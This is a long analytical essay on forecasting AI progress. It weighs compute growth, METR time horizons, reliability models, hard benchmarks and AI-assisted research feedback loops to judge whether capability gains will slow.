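The ECI shows no slowdown in 2026. The best score rose 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, and 15 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each score is uncertain by two to three points either way, so the difference between the two rates means little, but a return to 6 points a year would have been visible. The trend of 14 points a year still held in Epoch AI's update of 5 November, and Claude Fable 5.2 then scored above it.

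Some of the 2026 records came from using more compute to answer each question. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this, and they set several of the records.

| OpenAI model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

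Leaving out the Pro versions makes little difference. OpenAI's standard models rose from 153.3 with GPT-5.2 to 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in seven months, a rate of 13.5 points a year. But the standard versions may also have used more compute per answer over time, and the index doesn't adjust for that. Ord had warned that scores on a benchmark that doesn't account for cost could keep rising through inference spending alone.

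Comparisons at a known cost are better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding agent index while costing about 15% more per task. Astra also matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the company's general index with about a third of the output tokens. Higher spending can't explain much of either result.

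The index can test only the second part of Josh You's forecast. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the first part came true, that is, whether RL compute stopped growing tenfold every few months. If it did, progress at the frontier continued anyway, perhaps because of larger base models, better methods or AI's own contribution to research. Globaia, citing a METR assessment of 5 November, reports that progress at Anthropic had about doubled on the company's own version of the index.

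xAI's record does look like the slowdown he described. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, the company showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had caught up with pre-training. Grok 4 scored nearly 8 points higher than Grok 3, released earlier that year. Grok 4.5, released a year after Grok 4, gained only 7 more points, while the best score from any company rose by 15. This only hints at a slowdown from RL scaling, since a single company can fall behind for many reasons. xAI is also the only developer for which outsiders know even roughly when RL compute caught up with pre-training.

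Ord's forecast is still unresolved. In February 2026 he expected little slowing before 2027 because he thought leading developers could increase RL tenfold before it matched pre-training, and then tenfold again. He also warns in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that benchmarks may understate any slowdown in skills that a computer can't check.

If growth in the ECI returned to 6 points a year in January 2027, a forecast that extended the current trend would be 16 points too high by the end of 2028. Ord doesn't predict a slowdown that sharp. He expects compute scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He also allows that a new way of using compute could take over from the old ones, as happened recently when RL kept progress going after pre-training had slowed. Another change like that would make premise 4 false.

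## How slower compute growth would affect capabilities

Premise 3 of the fading argument is that slower growth in inputs means slower gains in capability. How much slower is an open question for compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original time-horizon paper, METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests that progress would depend more on algorithms if companies cut their investment in scaling. But in a model that Whitfill and colleagues published in November 2025, algorithms can't make up the difference, because algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

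### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model assumes that an AI system's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. If the relationship is a power function, then:

horizon = constant × (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^γ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. In continuous growth rates, the formula becomes:

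horizon growth = γ × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

By the ideas-production equation, efficiency growth settles at λ/β, or about 0.95, times the growth in compute for experiments. If developers also keep splitting their research compute between experiments and training runs in the same proportions, both grow as fast as the total, and:

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

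The first two factors are constant, so halving compute growth from two doublings a year (4x) to one (2x) also halves horizon growth. At 4x, the horizon doubles 0.45 × 1.95 × 2 ≈ 1.8 times a year, or about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. At 2x, it doubles about every 14 months. Going from a horizon of 5 hours to 160 hours, about a working month, takes five doublings, or just under three years at the first pace and almost six at the second.

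The historical record fits the model but can't confirm it. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew steadily up to 2025 at nearly the same rate. The same pattern would appear whether compute drove the horizons or better methods arrived independently. Compute growth never slowed in those years, so the claim about a slowdown comes from the model rather than from observation.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

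Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of the model directly. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models that share the same algorithms, with the same slope in every family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained with nearly identical methods.

A single shared slope fit the 30 data points with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The line levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest with too little text for its size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

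The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two model families, Qwen and Llama, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithmic progress would slow with compute. The assumption that it would accounts for nearly half of the predicted slowdown. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

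### Month-long tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing power a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. In their forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and then slows.

If the old trend continued, AI systems would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029. METR's original paper implies the same year, extrapolating from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. With slower compute growth, they would reach it in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by seven years.

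A reader's comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* reaches a similar date using plans for individual data centres. It predicts that in 2030–2032 the 50% horizon will be over a month, while the 80% horizon will still be under a month.

The delays differ because a slowdown affects only the doublings left when it starts. Suppose horizons double every seven months for 21 months, and every 14 months after that. The 80% horizon starts two doublings behind the 50% horizon.

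| Milestone | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months on the old trend | Months with the slowdown | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | 5 hours | 3 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 160 hours at 50% | 5 hours | 5 | 35 | 49 | 14 |
| 1,280 hours at 50% | 5 hours | 8 | 56 | 91 | 35 |
| 160 hours at 80% | 1.25 hours | 7 | 49 | 77 | 28 |

The slowdown in the published forecast is sharper than this. It delays AI's ability to complete week-long tasks by two years and month-long tasks by four. Since a month is about two doublings longer than a week, each doubling after the slowdown must take about a year longer than it otherwise would, or roughly 19 months.

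The delays could be longer still. The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data might mean that each extra order of magnitude of compute lengthens the horizon less than the one before. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and gives a delay of seven years for week-long tasks instead of two. The delay is longer because harder tasks need more compute under this curve, so more of the growth in compute has to happen after the slowdown. But the evidence for this curve is weak, and if returns to compute are rising instead, the original estimates of the delays are too long.

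### When AI supplies research labour

The model treats compute as the only research input, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference. This assumption excludes the main way that AI progress could avoid slowing along with compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

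A faster-growing workforce would change the result much more. In the same formula, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, research labour would have to grow about 7x a year to keep horizons growing at the old pace, compared with the 1.6x assumed for OpenAI's staff. No company could hire people that fast, but AI agents might supply that much labour.

METR found that the rate of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which suggests that the use of AI has begun to speed up AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the acceleration since October 2025 as 1.9x, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In the compute-only model, the rate of progress can't nearly double unless compute growth does too. However,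 METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

Compute could remain a tight constraint even with AI labour, because AI agents need compute both to run and to test their ideas. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a version of the AI Futures Project's model, in which agents do a growing share of the research. It estimates that cutting a company's research compute tenfold would make progress about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate relies partly on a poll of AI researchers. It also concerns a sudden cut rather than slower growth, so it can't be compared directly with the halving above.

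The post also points out a flaw in multiplying all past training compute by today's algorithmic efficiency. A more efficient training method doesn't improve models that a developer has already trained. The developer has to use new compute to benefit from it. A company with few chips therefore finds fewer improvements and is also slower to put them into its models.

### Faster growth since 2024

Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant γ from steady growth in both compute and horizons, but later data cast doubt on the steady growth in horizons. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper. A seven-month doubling time would have meant 2.4-fold growth.

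OpenAI's compute grew at much the same pace as before. Its capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026). Newer chips do more with each watt, so these figures understate the growth in compute, but that alone can't explain why horizons began growing so much faster. Either each increase in compute now has a larger effect or something else contributed. Reasoning models are an obvious candidate. If they gave a one-off gain, horizons could go back to growing with compute as they did before, but from a higher level.

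Measurement error is a less likely explanation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could distort the doubling time as well.

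The faster growth makes the 2033 date look too late. On the old trend, models would be able to do week-long tasks in about 2028, but according to news reports in November 2026, recent models could already do them. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September, then even with a seven-month doubling time, models would reach month-long tasks in late 2027, before the slowdown is forecast to begin. The 40-hour figure is uncertain, but a forecast that is right about the slowdown can still underpredict progress if it starts from too short a horizon.

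### Larger spending plans

OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since the forecast. In September 2025 it expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans 100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers*. By July 2026 its compute projection was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, but Stan warns that this total includes infrastructure, so it may cover more than the earlier ones.

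Spending growth still slows under a larger total if most of the increase comes early. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) gives planned training costs of $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for 2028 through 2030. Spending would double in 2027 but grow only about 1.3x a year afterwards.

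If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps rising 1.49x a year, training compute would grow 3x in 2027 and about 2x a year from 2028 to 2030. The continuous growth rate would fall by about 40%, which in the model lengthens a seven-month doubling time to nearly a year. This slowdown is much milder than the one in the original forecast, and OpenAI may well revise its plans again.

### Delays between buying chips and releasing models

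Capability growth would slow some time after compute growth did. The model's equations describe the rate at which growth eventually settles, and Whitfill and colleagues ignore the time needed to train and release a model. In an example from the comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would open in 2026, but their effects would show up in models through 2027.

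Developers can also hide a slowdown for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research compute for training runs and 90% for experiments. Growth in the total then falls from 4x a year to 2x, but the company keeps training compute growing 4x:

| Year after the slowdown | Total research compute | Training runs | Experiments |
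|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 800 | 640 | 160 |

Under the long-run formula for efficiency, horizon growth would be only about 28% lower in the first year and a third lower in the second, rather than half lower. In the third year, experiments would have less compute than the year before, so the company would probably have to stop shifting chips before then.

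Strong results in the first year or two of a compute slowdown would therefore be weak evidence against premise 3. Forecasters who lowered their expectations as soon as chip purchases slowed would probably underpredict progress during that period.

### Which forecasts would be too high

Once the slowdown reaches released models, anyone who still extrapolates the old trend will overpredict, and the error will grow with the length of the forecast. The size of the error also depends on which trend the forecaster uses. The table assumes that every forecast starts from the correct horizon.

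| Doubling time in the forecast | Actual doubling time | Error after 1 year | Error after 3 years | Error after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 1.8x too long | 5.9x too long | 20x too long |
| 4 months | 8 months | 2.8x too long | 23x too long | 180x too long |
| 7 months | 8 months | 1.2x too long | 1.6x too long | 2.1x too long |
| 18 months | 8 months | 1.8x too short | 5.7x too short | 18x too short |

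In the last three rows, growth is half its recent pace of a doubling every four months. Forecasts based on that recent pace would be far too high, while those based on the older trend of a doubling every seven months would be close for several years.

The last row shows the forecast of the LEAP panel's median expert, an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, which implies a doubling time of at least 18 months. That forecast would be too low unless horizon growth fell to less than a quarter of its recent rate.

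## Whether the missing capabilities are harder to reach

The LEAP panel's slow forecasts would make sense if the work AI still can't do is harder to reach than the work it can already do. Capability gains would then slow even if compute, data and methods kept improving at the same pace as before.

### Lower returns or a later start

The difficulty claim is that a tenfold rise in effective compute produces less improvement in capabilities AI still lacks than it did in those AI already has. A weaker claim is that the missing capabilities simply need more compute. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they lead to different forecasts.

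Suppose the log-odds of success on some kind of task rise steadily with effective compute:

log-odds of success = s × (log₁₀ effective compute − log₁₀ C)

C is the effective compute at which the success rate reaches 50%, and s is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. The weaker claim is that the missing capabilities have a higher C, while the difficulty claim is that they have a lower s. The table compares three capabilities: one that is close to being achieved, one that needs 100 times as much compute, and one that gains half as much from each tenfold increase.

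| Further tenfold increases | Nearly achieved | Needs 100x more compute | Half the gain per increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |

The last two columns both reach 90% after four increases, but a capability that only needs more compute stays near zero for a long time and then improves as quickly as earlier ones did. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a single score near zero whether s is low. They would need at least two scores and some idea of how much effective compute grew between them.

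Developers solve the easiest tasks first, so the remaining ones must be harder in some sense. That order doesn't by itself show that s varies between tasks, because the tasks with the lowest C would be solved first even if s were the same for all of them.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers while perception and movement are hard, the reverse of what people find. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' sight and movement but far less time to improve abstract thought.

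Erdil (2024) develops this into a forecast in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, far too little to specify a brain's 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning, and each person learns the rest. By age 30, that learning has taken the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. Training leading AI systems already takes at least as much compute and much more data, so where people still do better, their brains must have better algorithms. Erdil expects those algorithms to be best for skills that are evolutionarily old and mattered a great deal for survival.

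People differ little in skills that evolution has perfected, so he suggests that a wide gap between typical and top performers is a sign that AI will learn a task early. In December 2024 he expected AI to learn software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics late. AI has since progressed in software and mathematics as he expected.

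He later applied the same reasoning to cost. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. If the advantage keeps shrinking with each newly automated task, AI will need as much computation as a human brain for the last of them. This is partly why his median for automating all remote work was about 20 years away. However, Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at about 3% of a person's even as the tasks got longer, which doesn't fit a steadily shrinking advantage. METR's tasks are tidier than most remote work, so this finding may not apply to remote work in general.

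AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it is true. The essay also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of a skill that would be hard for AI. Then, around 2012, deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition, using ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

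Vision fits the weaker claim well, because it needed much more compute than 1980s computers could supply and improved quickly once researchers had it. Erdil's argument is also more about how much compute and data AI needs to match people than about how much each further increase adds. Neither version of the paradox gives much reason to think s is lower for the missing capabilities.

### Work that is hard to check

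A better argument that the missing capabilities are harder to reach comes from how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the result, and long or open-ended work seldom allows that. For example, developers can't have a model write a million legal arguments and immediately find out which ones would have won.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI models benefit in two ways when a task is easy to check. Developers can train them on more graded attempts, and the models can test their own work and fix mistakes as they go. He believes the second benefit matters more. Models' performance falls a lot from tasks they can check themselves to tasks that only a developer can grade in training, and falls less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

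Greenblatt also finds that models have poor judgment in many fields, and that it improves much more slowly than their general ability as agents. He suspects that judgment comes mostly from pre-training, which he thinks advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, judgment would improve at about that slower rate, as the difficulty claim predicts. But this is one researcher's impression from working with the models, and he expected unusually fast progress in pre-training in 2026. According to Wiblin, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves models at other kinds of work.

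Current models also lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training ends. An employee who has spent a year with a company's software knows things that a model has to work out again on each job. In late 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs without continual learning or some other major advance. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning and credits the improvement to more compute and data, which made the model less likely to fail at any one step.

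METR's tests may understate the effect of this gap, because the people who set the human times were also new to the software. Wiblin suggests that someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks. Measured against that person, a model's horizon would be a tenth as long. If horizons double every four months, models would make up that difference in about 13 months. Even then, the missing ability would delay progress by a fixed amount rather than reduce the gain from each increase in compute.

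### The cost of reliability

A company that wants to replace a worker needs AI to succeed far more than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time, then:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success, one twice as long has 25%, and one three times as long has 12.5%. Setting success to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

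t = h × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) = 0.32h

The prediction was fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon of 15 minutes was 25% of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It was much too high for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task suite. The predicted 80% horizon was 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, about 9% of the 50% horizon.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant failure rate after another researcher reanalysed METR's data. The revised model adds one number, k:

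success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the old model when k is 1. If k is lower, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so on very long tasks people do better than agents with the same 50% horizon, and on very short tasks they do worse. The table shows what the two models predict for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
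|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |

Even the revised model predicts a longer 80% horizon than METR measured. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, which would have explained the gap, but its estimated k was similar to those of other agents, and he suspects noise. The 99% figures are even less certain, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the revised model and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

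High reliability takes more progress, but that progress needn't be slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207. On that evidence, models reach 80% reliability at a given task length a fixed number of doublings after they reach 50%. For Opus 4.5, the lag is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at the recent pace.

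A continued fall in the ratio would support the difficulty claim, and it fell from 25% to 9% between those two Claude models. But by May 2026, METR's record 80% horizon was just over 3 hours, about seven times that of Opus 4.5. Although METR had changed its tasks by then and the new figure has a wide margin of error, there is no sign that reliability had stalled.

It is also unclear why agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task. An agent's failure rate could be constant within each task, and the combined curve would still look as if the rate fell, because some tasks are harder per minute than others and the easier ones make up most of the successes at long durations.

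Much of what looks like unreliability may be an inability to do particular tasks at all. If failures were mostly random slips, repeated attempts at most tasks near the 50% horizon would give mixed results. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that models solve about a third of tasks of this length every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Zhao also cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. More attempts won't help with tasks a model can't do, though a better model might.

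### Tests built to resist AI

Results on tests designed to be hard for AI count against the claim that the missing capabilities are harder to reach. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple visual games with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then complete a series of harder levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

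The score depends on how many moves the player makes. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the basic formula for each completed level is:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves and the AI takes 100, the AI scores 1%. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, and a player who leaves levels unfinished can't get full marks for the game.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That result used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a harness that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

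The squaring exaggerates the rise. For a player who finished every level equally efficiently, a score of 0.5% would mean taking 14 times as many moves as a person, and 62.7% would mean taking 1.3 times as many. The 125-fold gain in the score would then be an 11-fold gain in efficiency, which is still very fast for under six months.

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, took more than twice as long to saturate. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 problems to 43.

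Scores on MATH, whose rise surprised forecasters in 2022, went from 6.9% to 50.3% in about ten months, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. Scores on Tier 4, a much harder test, gained about 6.6 in 14 months, nearly twice as fast per month. This is the opposite of what the difficulty claim would suggest if inputs grew at similar rates in both periods. Inputs may not have grown at similar rates, since nobody knows how much effective compute grew in either period, and the newer models use far more compute on each answer.

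Designers also choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new benchmark nearly always start low. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how designers made each new version of ARC-AGI in response to progress on the previous one. It also reports that a model with only 7 million parameters scored 45% on the first version, so AI's difficulty with that version came partly from lacking a suitable method rather than scale.

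Supporters of the difficulty claim can reply that these tests are a biased sample. The games have fixed rules and short levels, and the mathematics problems have answers that a computer can check. Ord adds in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that benchmarks have become less representative since reasoning models arrived. Rapid gains on such tests are good evidence against lower returns for checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence about running a project or choosing what to research.

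### Results on less tidy work

Some newer tests use less tidy work. On GDPval, a set of office tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, according to Wiblin. The later graders were AI systems, which may have rated the model's answers too highly, and each task was still well defined.

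*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on longer computer jobs, in which they have to carry information between applications until the final product is complete. It has 108 workflows, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both binary accuracy, which counts only complete successes, and partial accuracy on OSWorld 2.0. It lets agents type system commands as well as click, while the main official baselines mostly rely on clicking, so a higher score than those baselines may partly reflect better tools.

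An agent's score can depend heavily on whether a benchmark counts partial or only complete success. On AA-Briefcase, which asks for a month of work in fields such as product management, Claude Fable completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time, though it did many of the parts well. If a task has 20 independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 84% of the time will meet all 20 in 3% of attempts. If it improves to 95% on each requirement, it will meet all 20 in 36% of attempts. A very low score for complete success can therefore rise a lot when an agent improves modestly on each part.

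Open-ended research gives clearer evidence of a real gap. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

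The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and searched the literature. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

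A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same way. The sample is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. These models are no longer the best. A test at a single point in time can show that judgment is behind engineering, but not whether judgment improves more slowly.

The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the grades that reinforcement learning needs. That would weaken the argument that AI is harder to train on work that is hard to check. But both of the reviewed papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

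Vending-Bench 2 tests an even messier task, running a simulated vending machine business that starts with $500. Within a year, the best final balance by any model rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Some newer models have done worse because their training made them less willing to use ruthless tactics, so the score doesn't measure ability alone.

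Andon Labs has gone further and put AI in charge of real shops. Its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and sold more than $10,000 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI manager sometimes forgot to order food, and once bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In San Francisco, the balance of a shop run by Claude fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin considers the shop's main weakness to be its lack of any long-term strategy. This matters more than the losses, since many new businesses run by people lose money too.

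He thinks models are getting better at messy work, but he knows of no test that can show whether they are catching up with their own performance on tidy work. The claim that the missing capabilities are harder to reach depends on that comparison. Present evidence shows that the gap exists, but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

### Which mistake forecasters make more often

If the missing capabilities improve less with each tenfold increase, forecasters who extend past trends will predict too much progress. In the first table, someone who expects a capability to go from 10% to 90% after two tenfold increases will be 40 points too high if each increase brings half the expected gain. Someone who wrongly assumes the gains will be halved will be 40 points too low, predicting 50% when the result is 90%.

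Slower growth in inputs would shrink the second error but not eliminate it. If effective compute grew only tenfold over the same period, the forecast would be 25% and the result would be 50%.

Since 2021, forecasters have overestimated difficulty more often on tasks that a computer can check. This mistake probably contributed to the low forecasts for MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad, and some respondents to the AI Digest survey called the Cybench tasks hard. Greenblatt also underestimated how far models could get on large software jobs with easily checked results. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives an older example. In 2013 Frey and Osborne predicted that computerisation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, but later developments in AI proved them wrong.

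Open-ended work has a different history from benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology describes decades in which reasoning systems, including IBM's Watson, did well in narrow demonstrations and then failed in real settings. People who extrapolated from the demonstrations expected too much. Nobody has systematically counted forecasts about open-ended work, so the forecasting record on benchmarks may not apply to it.

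Kirgis and colleagues' survey suggests how the two mistakes can occur together. Before seeing any results, they asked twelve collaborators what they expected the research agents to achieve. The collaborators overestimated the difficulty of the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. But their doubts about the agents' judgment were justified. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the group's median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was only 30%.

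## AI research done by AI as a new source of error

AI agents can speed up research even without good judgment. If they write the code, run the experiments and fix what breaks, people can test more of their own ideas in the same time. Premise 4 of the fading argument is that no new input will replace the ones that slow down, and research labour from AI is the most likely exception.

### How the loop works

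Better models speed up research, which yields better methods, which in turn yield better models. Many people call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any such feedback and others only for full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. They call that a self-sustaining acceleration.

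The answer depends on two opposing effects. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI more useful as a researcher, but the next gain is harder to find, as in the ideas-production equation. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies research output by s, and the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h ÷ s

The loop sustains itself when s is greater than h. In the table, h is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

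| Doubling of efficiency | No help from AI (s = 1) | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Third | 48 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Fourth | 96 | 28 | 12 | 6 |
| All four | 180 | 78 | 48 | 35 |

With s at 1.5, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but four doublings take 78 months instead of 180, so even a weak loop can change a forecast a lot. If staff and compute are also growing, an even smaller contribution from AI is enough to keep the pace steady.

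80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a version of the same condition. Doubling efficiency makes the AI researchers running on the same chips twice as effective, so s is 2. The loop then sustains itself if doubling research effort more than doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research suggest there is a good chance that it does, but it may not.

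An improvement also takes time to speed up research, because the company first has to train a new model and put it to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the loop. If the delay is long, even a strong loop will take a while to show up in capabilities.

### Limits on the speed-up

Work that AI can't speed up soon takes most of the time. If 80% of research runs 10 times faster and the rest stays the same:

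overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10) = 3.6

Even if AI instantly did the work that takes up 80% of research time, research would go only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit, known as Amdahl's law. As Claude writes more of the company's code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

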